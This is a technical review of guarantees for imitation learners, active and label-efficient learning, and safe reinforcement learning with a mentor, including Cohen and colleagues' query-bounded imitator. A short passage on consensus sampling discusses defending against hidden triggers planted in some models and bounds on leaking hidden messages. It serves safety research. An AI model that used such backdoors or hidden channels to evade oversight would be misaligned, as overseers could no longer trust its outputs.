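The divergence in Theorem 4 is an average under the imitator, and it would be infinite if the imitator could do anything the demonstrator never does. An ordinary Bayesian imitator has a guarantee only for the divergence in the other direction, which is averaged under the demonstrator. If such an imitator crosses the solid line with probability 0.01 and the demonstrator never does, the divergence from demonstrator to imitator is about 0.01 for that step, but the divergence from imitator to demonstrator is infinite. The gap used in Theorem 3 would be 0.02, which also looks harmless.

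Cohen and colleagues conclude that there may be events that only the demonstrator would cause, but none that only the imitator would. This suits a system whose designers mainly fear harmful acts, but the imitator may neglect some of the demonstrator's rarer habits. When she turns right 10 per cent of the time but a rival policy rules out right turns, the car turns right only if the imitator asks her and she chooses to, which happens 1 per cent of the time.

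At any single step, though, the imitator cannot drop such an action entirely while the true policy is in the top set. The minimum probability that the top policies give the action is at most θ below the demonstrator's probability d. Since θ is the probability of a query, a large shortfall means frequent queries. Counting her answers to those queries, the action's total probability is at least d².

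### Events that the demonstrator makes unlikely

Earlier theories of imitation assume that the loss from a mistake has a known upper limit. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption misses what people care about most. Humans keep the probability of most devastating events below 1 per cent, so an increase from one in a billion to 1 per cent should worry us much more than an increase from 1 to 2 per cent. If the demonstrator never lets an event happen, her reason for preventing it may be arbitrarily strong.

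Theorem 5 applies to any event, however bad. Let p be the probability that the event happens in the first t steps if the demonstrator always acts. Let P be the probability that it happens under the imitator and the true policy stays in the top set for the whole run. The theorem gives an upper bound on P in terms of p.

The difficulty in the proof is that Theorem 1 limits queries only on average over all runs. A rare event could consist of exactly those runs in which the imitator asks far more than usual, and with more queries the factors 1 + θ multiply to a larger number. If runs of this kind have probability P, the average sum of cubed query probabilities within them can be as high as s/P without exceeding the overall limit. The average sum of the θs within them is then at most (t²s/P)^(1/3), and the product of the factors gives

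P ≤ p × exp( (t²s/P)^(1/3) )

Because P appears on both sides, Cohen and colleagues solve for it and obtain the published form:

P ≤ t²s / [ ln( t²s/(27p) ) − 3 ln ln( 1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3)) ) ]³

When p is extremely small, the right-hand side is close to t²s divided by the cube of ln(1/p). It tends to zero as p does, but very slowly. To make it a thousand times smaller, ln(1/p) has to be about ten times larger, so p would have to fall from, for example, 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

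The event can also happen in a run where the true policy has dropped out. Such runs have a total probability of at most α/w, so the event's probability under the imitator is at most P + α/w. If α is a hundredth of w, this bound is at least 1 per cent for every event, even one with a probability of one in a billion under the demonstrator. The designers could set α to a billionth of w, but t²s grows as α⁻³, so the first part of the guarantee becomes much weaker.

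### Testing the bounds on an easy case

Consider a case that should suit the theorems, with two actions and two equally weighted candidates. Then w = 1/2. Setting α to 0.05 keeps the true policy in the top set with a probability of at least 90 per cent, and

s = 2 × 0.05⁻³ × (24/0.5 + 12) = 2 × 8,000 × 60 = 960,000

The cube root of s is about 98.65. Since (1 − α/w)² is 0.9², or 0.81, Theorem 4 limits the divergence over t steps to about 121.8 × t^(2/3), plus 0.1.

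A much simpler argument also gives a limit. A query probability can't exceed 1, so no action becomes more than twice as likely, and no history of t steps becomes more than 2ᵗ times as likely. The divergence is then at most t ln 2, or 0.693t, apart from the same small constant. Theorem 4 improves on this only when

121.8 × t^(2/3) < 0.693 × t

which requires t to exceed about 175.7³, or 5.4 million steps.

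Theorem 5 gives a limit on P below 1 only if the inequality in its proof rules out P = 1, which requires p < exp(−t^(2/3) s^(1/3)). For 1,000 steps, t^(2/3) s^(1/3) is 100 × 98.65 = 9,865, so the theorem is informative only for events with a probability below e⁻⁹⁸⁶⁵ under the demonstrator. The doubling argument is informative whenever p is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about e⁻⁶⁹³.

The exponent 9,865 is also Theorem 1's upper bound on the expected number of queries in these 1,000 steps, so the proof of Theorem 5 allows almost ten times as many queries as there are steps. The table shows how the comparison changes over longer runs. Its last column applies to both theorems, because the doubling argument allows a divergence of t ln 2 and is informative about events with p below exp(−t ln 2).

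| Steps | Theorem 4: limit on divergence | Theorem 5: p must be below e to the minus | Doubling argument: t ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12,200 | 9,865 | 693 |
| 1 million | 1.2 million | 990,000 | 690,000 |
| 10 million | 5.7 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |
| 1 billion | 122 million | 99 million | 693 million |

Theorem 5 gives a tighter limit than the doubling argument after about 2.9 million steps, but by then both limits are below 1 only for events with probabilities below roughly e⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, the doubling argument gives a limit below 1 for the first 29 steps, while Theorem 5 never does, however long or short the run.

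The imitator can do far better than these figures. Suppose there are two candidates, which turn left at every step with probability 0.9 and 0.1, and the first is the demonstrator. The rival drops out once her answers include two more left turns than right turns, which takes about 2.4 answers on average. The total divergence up to that point is about 0.09, and it doesn't grow afterwards because the imitator then matches her probabilities exactly. Theorem 4's bound on the total divergence over 1,000 steps is more than 12,000.

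A tighter version of Theorem 1 would not solve the whole problem. In the travel-agency simulation, the imitator asked about 487 times per run. Even if that number replaced the theoretical ceiling, the factors 1 + θ would typically multiply to at least 2⁴⁸⁷, or about 10¹⁴⁶. The product is so large because every uncertain step contributes its worst-case factor. In the simulation, each recommendation was at most twice as likely as under the demonstrator, and one bad choice did not make the next one more likely. A more useful bound would have to account for which steps can contribute to a harmful event.

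### Can more data bring the total to zero?

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano asked Cohen about a stronger guarantee, that the probability of a catastrophe be at most 1 + ε times what it is under the demonstrator. He expected the number of queries to grow at least as fast as 1/ε. He needed a small ε for HCH, his proposal for answering hard questions with a large tree of imitated people who consult one another. With N imitations in the tree, he thought ε might have to be as small as 1/N. If each imitation multiplies the risk by 1 + ε, the total factor is (1 + ε)ᴺ, which stays below 2.72 when ε is 1/N.

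Cohen thought the method could probably achieve this but had not proved it. He was 75 per cent confident that the weakness was in his proof technique, not the algorithm. Christiano then asked how much training data would bring the divergence between whole trajectories down to ε. Cohen replied that his bound on the divergence "won't approach zero", however much data there was.

In the formula for s, the term 24/w + 12 is at least 36, even if a long initial run of queries raises w almost to 1. With two actions, s is at least 72, so Theorem 4's limit is above 4 even for a single step. The doubling argument gives 0.69 for one step.

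In the same discussion, the commenter adamShimi worried that behaviour could drift further in every round of repeated imitation, where each new system copies one built from the previous imitator. Cohen expected the bounds to chain together but grow. The limits on probability ratios do chain, because a factor of 1.3 in each of two rounds gives at most 1.69 overall. Limits on KL divergence do not, since two policies can each be arbitrarily close to a third in KL divergence and still have an infinite divergence between them, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove.

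### What the theorems still establish

The guarantee is strongest for things the demonstrator would never do. Zero doubled any number of times is still zero, so an event that is impossible under her policy can happen only if the true policy drops out of the top set. By Theorem 2, the chance of this is at most α/w over an unlimited run, however large s is. The imitator that crosses the solid line with probability 1/t would almost certainly cross it at some point in such a run, which would violate this guarantee.

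An event with a tiny but positive probability under the demonstrator is harder to control over a long run. If that probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the doubling argument gives a useful limit for only about the first 330 steps. For longer runs, a useful limit requires the query probabilities to shrink quickly. This happens when the candidates differ clearly and often, but Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee it.

Theorems 3 and 4 also show that, as long as the true policy stays in the top set, the imitator's choices converge to the demonstrator's and the average divergence per step tends to zero, even in an environment that never restarts. Cohen and colleagues describe these as the first formal results for an imitation learner in such a setting, and say that earlier work gave little reason to think an imitator could succeed there.

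## What do other theories of learning from few labels guarantee?

The upper bound on queries in Cohen and colleagues' theorems is very high, partly because the theorems cover random behaviour in an environment that never restarts. Other theories also bound the number of answers, or labels, that a learner needs from a person. Many give far smaller numbers because they assume more about the person and the setting or allow the learner some mistakes.

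### Accurate or silent

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined a framework, usually called KWIK, in which the learner may never guess. An adversary picks the true hypothesis from a set the learner knows, then presents cases one at a time. For each case, the learner either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know". It sees the correct output only when it doesn't predict. A run fails if any prediction is wrong by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The theory is about how often the learner must answer "I don't know" to meet this requirement.

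A learner with N hypotheses that each predict a definite output can keep every hypothesis that fits the answers so far, predict when those hypotheses all agree, and ask when they don't. Each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most N − 1 times, the same count as in Christiano's hard case with N candidate policies.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with one troublemaker and one peacemaker among its regulars. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker, and the owner wants to predict fights without knowing who is who. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner needs at most 89 answers. Memorising the result for every group could take 1,024. The owner would usually need far fewer than 89. For example, if a fight breaks out when three regulars are in the bar, only 21 of the 90 pairs remain possible.

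Some problems need all N − 1 answers. Suppose a manager approves all but one of about a million (2²⁰) possible requests. A learner that must never make a mistake has to ask about each new request until it finds the exception, which can take 1,048,575 questions. If the learner is allowed to make mistakes and hears about each one, it can approve everything and will be wrong only once. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses an example of this form to show how many extra questions a ban on mistakes can require.

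A learner that always follows the majority of the surviving hypotheses makes at most log₂ N mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. With a million hypotheses, it makes at most 19 mistakes and asks no questions, whereas a learner that makes no mistakes may ask up to 999,999 questions.

### Trading mistakes for questions

Sayedi and colleagues worked out the cases between these two extremes. A learner allowed one mistake counts the surviving hypotheses on each side of a yes-or-no decision. If the smaller side has fewer than √N members, the learner follows the larger side. Otherwise it asks.

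Before the first mistake, every question eliminates at least √N hypotheses, so there can be at most √N questions. If the learner then makes its mistake, the true hypothesis was on the smaller side, so fewer than √N hypotheses are left. Asking about every remaining disagreement takes at most another √N questions. The total is 2√N, and a threshold that changes as the learner goes along lowers it to about √(2N). For k permitted mistakes, a similar rule gives

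"I don't know" answers ≤ (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1))

With a million hypotheses, the upper bound on the number of questions is 999,999 if the learner may make no mistakes, about 1,414 if it may make one, 300 if it may make two, and 60 if it may make five.

Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, the only safe method is to try each floor from the bottom up, which can take 100 drops in a 100-floor building. With two eggs, about 14 drops are enough, because you can skip floors with the first egg.

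The savings depend on feedback that an imitator doesn't get when it acts by itself. In this version of the framework, the learner sees the correct answer after every prediction, so it knows when it has made its one allowed mistake. Without that feedback, an imitator could repeat the same error indefinitely while believing that it hadn't yet made a mistake.

The compromise has had some use in learning from a teacher. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison replaced the mistake-bound learners in an earlier apprenticeship method with learners that combine the two approaches. Their agent learns from both demonstrations and its own exploration.

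### Noisy answers and missing hypotheses

A person whose choices vary gives noisy answers, and the learner then has to predict probabilities instead of definite outputs. Li and colleagues' simplest case is a biased coin. If the learner could see the coin's true probability of heads, one question would be enough. Since it sees only heads or tails, it needs

(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

questions. To get within 0.1 of the true probability with 95 per cent confidence takes about 185 questions, and to get within 0.01 takes about 18,400. For N candidates that each predict a probability, the number of questions is of order (N/ε²) ln(N/δ), so the learner pays for the noise on top of the dependence on N. For linear functions of d variables, the bound rises from d without noise to roughly d³/ε⁴ with it. Li and colleagues left it as an open problem whether every method for exact answers has a noisy counterpart.

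Accuracy within ε is also a weaker guarantee for an imitator than it sounds. Suppose the demonstrator never crosses the solid white line, and the learner gives crossing it a probability of 0.01. The learner is accurate to within 0.01, but if it sampled its actions from this prediction at every step, it would have a 63 per cent chance of crossing within 100 steps.

All these results assume that the true hypothesis is in the set. If it isn't, the KWIK definition still requires a limit on the number of questions, but it no longer requires the predictions to be accurate. The elimination method, for example, stops asking questions once only one hypothesis remains, even if it is wrong.

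Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the KWIK definition so that the best available hypothesis can have some error. An efficient learner of this kind can still be used to build an efficient reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards. But they found that learning can be substantially slower than under the original definition, even on simple problems.

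### A fixed budget of labels

Label-efficient prediction drops the assumption that one of the candidates is right. A forecaster predicts a sequence over n rounds using N candidate predictors, and it sees the true outcome only when it asks. Its regret is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single candidate. The sequence can be anything, including one that an adversary designed.

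Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, found matching upper and lower bounds for a forecaster with a budget of m labels. The best achievable regret is of order

n × √(ln N / m)

In the worst case, the forecaster can do no better than to ask at random, with probability m/n in each round, regardless of what the candidates predict. When it asks, it divides each candidate's loss by the probability of asking, which makes the estimated total losses correct on average. If that probability is 1/100, one observed mistake counts as a hundred.

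Suppose there are a thousand candidates and a million rounds. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 labels allow a regret of about 26,000 mistakes, or 2.6 per cent of the rounds. Quadrupling the labels halves the regret, and asking in every round reduces it to about 2,600. Far fewer labels are enough if the designers only want the average regret per round to tend to zero. In the conference version of the paper, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) report that the number of queries then needs to grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

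Tossing a coin wastes labels when the candidates agree. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, looked for the lowest probability of asking that leaves the worst-case guarantee intact. If one candidate never errs and a share a of the surviving candidates is in the minority, the forecaster can ask with probability

1 / log₂(1/a)

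The learner always asks for a label when the candidates split evenly, half the time when a quarter of them disagree with the rest, and a tenth of the time when one in 1,024 does. Its expected number of mistakes still doesn't exceed log₂ N.

When no candidate is perfect, the probability of asking is close to 4a(1 − a), where a is now the minority's share of the weight. If one candidate is better than all the others by a margin Δ in every round, the forecaster asks for roughly √n/Δ² labels over n rounds. For a million rounds and a Δ of 0.2, that is about 25,000 labels. In the worst case, however, a forecaster with the best possible regret needs a number of labels proportional to n.

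Like mutual information, this rule is not very sensitive to disagreement from a candidate with little weight. If only one candidate predicts a stop at the warning light, and it has 1 per cent of the weight, the forecaster asks only about 4 per cent of the time. This is acceptable in Castro and colleagues' setting because one mistake adds only one unit to the regret.

In these protocols the forecaster sees the answer only after predicting, so asking never prevents a mistake in that round. An imitator asks before anyone acts. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies a learner that can find out the best action before it acts and gets feedback only on the rounds when it asks. Its regret is of order n² ln N / m². In the example with a thousand candidates and a million rounds, if the learner makes 100,000 queries, the new bound is about 700 and the older one about 8,300.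 With only 10,000 queries, the older bound is lower.

### Asking about close decisions

Selective sampling is a third approach, in which the learner asks when it can't tell which action the person prefers. In the simplest version, which is linear, each situation has d numerical features, and the person's preference depends on a weighted sum of them with unknown weights.

An example from Li and colleagues shows why a linear learner can often do without a label. An agent looks for the lowest-cost route through a network, where the cost of each road is a weighted sum of three features. It has learned that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. It can work out by subtraction that a road with features (0, 1, 1) costs 2, although it has never taken that road. No combination of the two known costs gives the cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1), so the agent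 has to find out. With three features, it has to find out a road's cost at most three times. An agent that guessed equal weights would fit all its data but keep taking a route that costs 13 and never discover the one that costs 12.

When the person's answers are noisy, the learner estimates the weights and calculates how far off its estimate for the current situation could be. It also calculates the margin, which is the gap in probability between the person's most likely action and the next most likely. If it estimates that she brakes with probability 0.8, give or take 0.1, braking is the more likely action even at the low end of that range, so it doesn't ask. If the estimate is 0.55, give or take 0.1, braking might not be the more likely action, so it asks.

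Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, extended this rule to general classes of models and to more than two actions. Let C be the number of rounds in which the person's true margin is ε or less. For N models, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

regret ≤ εC + ln N / ε

queries ≤ C + E × ln N / ε²

Both bounds hold for whichever ε makes them smallest. E is the eluder dimension of a class of models, which is the length of the longest sequence of situations where, at each new situation, some model in the class is clearly wrong despite nearly matching the truth on all the earlier ones. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Gene Li, 2025) describes a closely related quantity as the longest sequence of adversarially chosen points that a learner must see before it can estimate the policy everywhere else.

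For linear models, E is of order d, and d times the logarithm of the number of rounds replaces ln N. Suppose there are ten features and a million rounds, and the person always prefers one action by more than 70 to 30. The margin is then above 0.4, so C is zero, and the bound is about 8,600 queries, ignoring constant factors. But for a finite class, E can be as large as N − 1, which gives the same count as the KWIK framework.

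A better proof could not remove this dependence. Sekhari and colleagues construct a class of √n models for which any learner that makes fewer than √n queries has a regret of at least √n on some problem. Over a million rounds, a learner that makes fewer than a thousand queries therefore has a regret of at least a thousand on some problem.

The term C means that the learner may ask at every close decision. If the demonstrator turns left half the time at a fork, a selective sampler can keep asking there however well it knows her habits, because her two options remain equally likely. Cohen and colleagues' imitator stops asking once its plausible policies agree that she turns left half the time. Selective sampling also has a different goal. It aims to find her more likely action and always take it, which would remove the variety that the travel agent's clients want.

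Close decisions can be less of a burden for a learner that may abstain, since it doesn't have to settle them. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) analyses a learner that can choose either of two labels or abstain. The aim is for total regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds and for the number of queries to grow only logarithmically.

### Imitation when the task restarts

In active imitation learning, unlike in the settings discussed so far, the learner's predictions determine which situations come next, but the task restarts after a fixed number of steps. Judah and colleagues developed an early theory of active imitation learning in 2014, in which a learner with a simulator asks about individual situations instead of watching whole demonstrations.

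The imitation version of Sekhari and colleagues' method runs for many episodes of H steps. The learner acts, asks for the expert's choice if the estimated margin is small compared with its uncertainty, and retrains. Sekhari and colleagues proved a bound that counts only the close decisions that a good policy would meet, where a good policy always takes the action the expert is more likely to take. Applying their earlier bound directly would count every close decision the learner meets, and a bad learner could meet a great many. For example, a human driver is usually sure what to do on roads she chose, but she may be unsure in an emergency she would never have caused. The number of queries also grows with the eluder dimension of the models at each step.

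They also proved that a learner with only recordings of a noisy expert can need exponentially more demonstrations as H grows. If the expert takes the better action 70 per cent of the time, fewer than one in a thousand of her demonstrations follow the good policy through 20 steps. A learner that can ask avoids this problem because it can reach the later situations itself and collect several answers there. In an experiment with a simulated cart that balances a pole, the method matched learners that asked at every step, with far fewer queries.

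Foster and colleagues found in 2024 that plain copying can keep errors from growing with the length of the task. This seems to conflict with Sekhari and colleagues' result because the two learners have different goals. Foster and colleagues' learner tries to do as well as the expert does, including her random errors, while Sekhari and colleagues' learner tries to do as well as she would without them.

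Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, read Foster and colleagues' result as showing that asking has no clear advantage over recordings when the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. They found that asking does have an advantage when the learner can't. Their learner needs to represent only the expert's value function, which is the total reward to expect after each action if the expert takes over from there. For example, an expert might choose between two equally good routes by some elaborate habit, and it is easier to learn that the routes are equally good than to learn the habit.

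If the learner can ask the expert about situations it reaches itself, it comes within ε of the expert's expected reward after a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions. The bound also grows as H⁵/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies it by 16. Viano and colleagues proved that a learner with only recordings, and no further assumptions, needs an amount of data that grows with the number of possible situations or with the complexity of the expert's policy. In their tests on simulated control tasks, the method outperformed behaviour cloning and DAgger, most clearly when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the expert's. But a learner that matches only the expert's reward may act quite differently from the expert, and the guarantee doesn't cover harms that the reward leaves out.

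*On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) studies the case where no candidate policy matches the expert. It constructs tasks in which the regret of any learner that picks one candidate per round grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This happens because every candidate does badly in the situations it brings about itself, while some fixed candidate would have been right about at least half of all the situations collected.

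They fix this by drawing a new candidate at random at every step within an episode, using probabilities that the learner adjusts over time. The average regret then falls to ε after on the order of 1/ε² labels. Kosoy worried about this kind of mixing, and the theorem permits the crashes it could cause as long as they don't raise the average loss too much.

### Models that must agree before they answer

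Consensus sampling gives a guarantee without any labels. The full algorithm of Kalai and colleagues runs for up to R rounds. In each round, it draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

average of the lowest few probabilities / average of all the probabilities

Here "few" is the number of models the designers assume to be safe. The algorithm abstains if it rejects R answers in a row.

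The three driving policies turn left with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and we assume that two of them are safe. Each round proposes a left turn with probability 0.533 and accepts that proposal with probability 0.35/0.533, or about 0.66. The chance of abstaining is 0.4 after one round, 0.064 after three and about 0.01 after five.

More rounds also allow more risk, because for every prompt and every definition of harm, the probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average risk of the safest models. Kalai and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off between abstention and worst-case risk. They also showed that an answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a hidden message, although leaks can add up over repeated prompts.

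The algorithm is useful only if the safe models overlap, meaning they often give similar probabilities to the same answers. Kalai and colleagues call this requirement a crucial limitation, because experiments have found very little overlap even between harmless language models. They expect the method to work better against a hidden trigger planted in a few models than against prompts that trick most current models in the same way.

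*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that abstains less often. If every round ends in rejection, it tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. Kalai and colleagues' proof doesn't cover answers that their test has rejected, so this variant needs a separate argument for its safety.

Unlike an imitator, neither algorithm learns from abstaining, so two models that disagree about a prompt will disagree in the same way if it comes up again.

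### Every error or only the average?

The table compares the guarantees, where N is the number of candidates. The guarantees for selective sampling and for imitation with restarts omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Framework | What it assumes | What may go wrong | How many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK, exact answers | The true hypothesis is a candidate | Nothing | N − 1 |
| KWIK with k mistakes | The same, and the learner hears about its mistakes | k mistakes, at any time | (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) |
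| KWIK, noisy answers | The true probabilities are a candidate | Errors up to ε each time; the run fails with probability δ | Order (N/ε²) ln(N/δ) |
| Label-efficient prediction | Nothing about the sequence | Order n√(ln N/m) more mistakes than the best candidate | m, fixed in advance |
| Selective sampling | The person's preferences fit one of the models | Regret of εC + ln N/ε | C + E ln N/ε² |
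| Imitation with restarts | The same at each step of an episode | Lower total reward than a good policy | Grows with E and with the close decisions a good policy meets |
| Consensus sampling | Several models are safe and overlap | On each prompt, up to R times the safest models' average risk | None, but it may abstain |
| Bayesian imitator | The true policy is a candidate, and α is well below w | The true policy drops out with probability up to α/w; otherwise no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely | t^(2/3) s^(1/3) in t steps |

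KWIK learning limits the size of every error, since one inaccurate prediction makes the whole run a failure. Consensus sampling and the Bayesian imitator limit the probability that each output or action is harmful. These limits add up over repeated use. If the safest models have an average risk of one in a billion per prompt and R is 5, the risk over a million prompts can reach about 0.5 per cent.

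Label-efficient prediction, selective sampling and the theories of imitation with restarts limit only the total or average error. A forecaster allowed a regret of 26,000 mistakes meets its guarantee even if all of them fall on the most dangerous decisions. Li and colleagues noted that, for this reason, selective sampling and label-efficient methods can't serve as KWIK learners, but left open whether an adapted form of selective sampling could.

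Designers could make the loss reflect the damage, but these theorems require the loss to have a known maximum, and the regret bound grows in proportion to it. If a crash counts as a loss of a million units and a badly worded greeting as a loss of one, the permitted regret rises from 26,000 units to 26 billion, which allows 26,000 crashes. A limit on the average may still be enough where the task restarts, because a crash then ruins only one episode out of many.

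## What is known about agents that can ask a mentor where mistakes are permanent?

An agent that seeks reward has to find out which actions yield it, and may make a permanent mistake while doing so. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. In one environment, the agent receives one unit of reward at every step as long as it takes action a, but taking action b even once puts it permanently in a state with no reward, which Kosoy calls a trap. In a second environment, a and b swap roles. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart before it acts, so any learning rule does badly in at least one of them.

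Most theories of learning from reward assume there are no traps, or that the task restarts. Others compare the agent with a better policy that starts from wherever the agent has ended up. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that an agent in a trap counts as a success under this comparison, because all actions are equally good when none can bring any reward.

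A mentor can supply the missing knowledge. In the theories below, the agent lets her decide, rather than relying on her to watch and step in when she sees danger. Cohen and Hutter warn that a watching mentor might not recognise a dangerous series of actions, even if she would never have taken it herself. These agents seek reward or try to avoid catastrophe, and some can learn to do better than the mentor, which an imitator does not try to do.

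### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent of 2020 keeps a weighted list of world-models and another of mentor models. At each step it adds world-models to a set, most probable first, until their combined posterior weight exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across that set.

To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were true. It asks the mentor when this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when that worst-case value is zero. In the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.

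The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before, such as the car driving onto a railway line. Besides the true world-model, the agent's list contains a second model that makes the same predictions until the car drives onto a railway line and then predicts zero reward for ever. As long as the car stays off railway lines, both models fit the evidence equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If β is close enough to 1, the second model is always among those the agent plans against, so driving onto the line has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else, or asks the mentor if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

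Let w_μ be the prior weight of the true world-model, and c the ratio of the twin's weight to it. Then

P(the agent is never the first to cause E) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c × w_μ)

If w_μ is 0.01 and the twin is a million times less probable than the truth, β has to be 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ to give a 99 per cent guarantee. The proof tracks the inverse of the true model's weight, just as the imitator's Theorem 2 tracks the inverse of the true policy's weight.

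The designers do not have to describe E. One value of β protects against every event whose twin has enough weight, including disasters that nobody has thought of. But a program must be able to recognise the event within the time and memory limits that the designers set for the world-models. The true world-model must also be on the list, and the rewards that the agent actually receives must stay above some positive minimum.

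The protection against an event also ends once that event has happened. If the mentor once drives onto a railway line to get around an accident, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. It still covers narrower events that have never happened, such as driving onto the line when a train is in sight.

Pessimism doesn't make the agent behave like its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, and an observer can eventually distinguish the agent from the mentor. Choosing heads more often is an improvement if the reward measures what people want. The imitator's guarantee, by contrast, limits how much more likely any action can become, regardless of its reward.

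### Delegating actions that may be unsafe

Cohen and Hutter prove no rates, so their agent could take arbitrarily long to match the mentor. Kosoy obtained explicit bounds by assuming a much smaller setting, with finitely many states and actions and N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor. The mentor must be what Kosoy calls ε-sane, which means that the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap and, in every state, has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

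Because the mentor never enters a trap, any action she might take in a state is safe there, and the agent uses this to test whether its own actions are safe. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It discards hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the agent lets her decide.

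Suppose the chosen hypothesis recommends overtaking a lorry. Kosoy's agent overtakes if every surviving hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of doing so, even a small one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator would overtake only with the lowest of these probabilities. Kosoy's agent can therefore outperform its mentor. If she takes the best action one time in ten, the agent can learn to take it nearly every time.

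*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* describes an earlier setting in which only the mentor could see the reward. Its regret bound needed the stronger assumption that the mentor is more likely to choose the optimal action than any other.

For an agent that plans about n steps ahead, the regret is at most of order n^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most of order n^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on delegations rises tenfold and the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth. But both bounds also grow as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an ε of 0.1, the regret bound is informative only for horizons of at least 28 million steps, ignoring a constant that Kosoy does not specify. With a thousand hypotheses, the minimum is about 8 × 10¹⁹ steps. The designers also have to fix the horizon in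 advance, because the agent's settings depend on it.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

If there were finitely many states, an agent that ran for long enough could ask about every one, but a driver never meets exactly the same scene twice. Plaut and colleagues therefore allow infinitely many states, each described by n numbers, and assume that the mentor's advice carries over between similar ones. Specifically, copying in one state what the mentor did in another changes the chance of catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two states. For example, X-rays that show spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably indicate similar risks. According to the paper, without such an assumption no agent can be sure of avoiding catastrophe, even if the mentor's policy is simple.

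The agent trains an ordinary learner to predict the mentor's choices. It takes the predicted action if the mentor has already chosen that action in a state within distance r of the current one. Otherwise it asks her. It also asks at random times to keep the learner accurate.

If the learner predicts that the mentor would drive on in light rain, and she has driven on in similar rain before, the agent drives on. In its first snow, the agent has no similar example to follow, so it asks. The learner can still be wrong in a familiar state, but the error does little harm because the mentor took the same action in a very similar state.

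Regret here means the agent's extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor's, added up over all steps. Most theories require only that the average regret per step tends to zero, which is too weak when mistakes are permanent. If an agent adds a 1/T chance of a crash at each of T steps, its average regret tends to zero as T grows, but it still has about a 63 per cent chance of crashing. Plaut and co-authors therefore required the total regret to tend to zero, first in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* and then in this paper.

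The total extra risk is lower when designers plan for a longer run, because they choose a smaller r. The agent then relies only on closer precedents. The total does not fall over the course of any one run.

Under the same condition, Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times its total regret. The factor of T appears because one departure from the mentor's policy can reduce reward by up to one unit at every later step, as in Ross and Bagnell's T² bound for behaviour cloning. Even a constant total regret would let the permitted shortfall grow as fast as T, making the guarantee uninformative about long runs. The agent never observes rewards, so it can learn to do about as well as the mentor but cannot find out how to do better.

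The proof needs a learner that makes few wrong predictions, so the mentor's policy must be deterministic and belong to a known class that isn't too rich. If the environment can present any state at any time, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that the worst possible sequence of states can force on the best possible learner.

This condition excludes some very simple classes. Suppose the mentor brakes whenever the car ahead is closer than some fixed distance. An adversary can cause an unlimited number of mistakes by repeatedly choosing distances between the longest at which she is known to brake and the shortest at which she is known not to. The environment cannot concentrate on such a narrow range if no group of states is ever more than a fixed number of times as likely as under some baseline distribution. Under that restriction, a class is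 learnable if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of states for which the class contains every possible combination of answers, and for braking distances it is 1.

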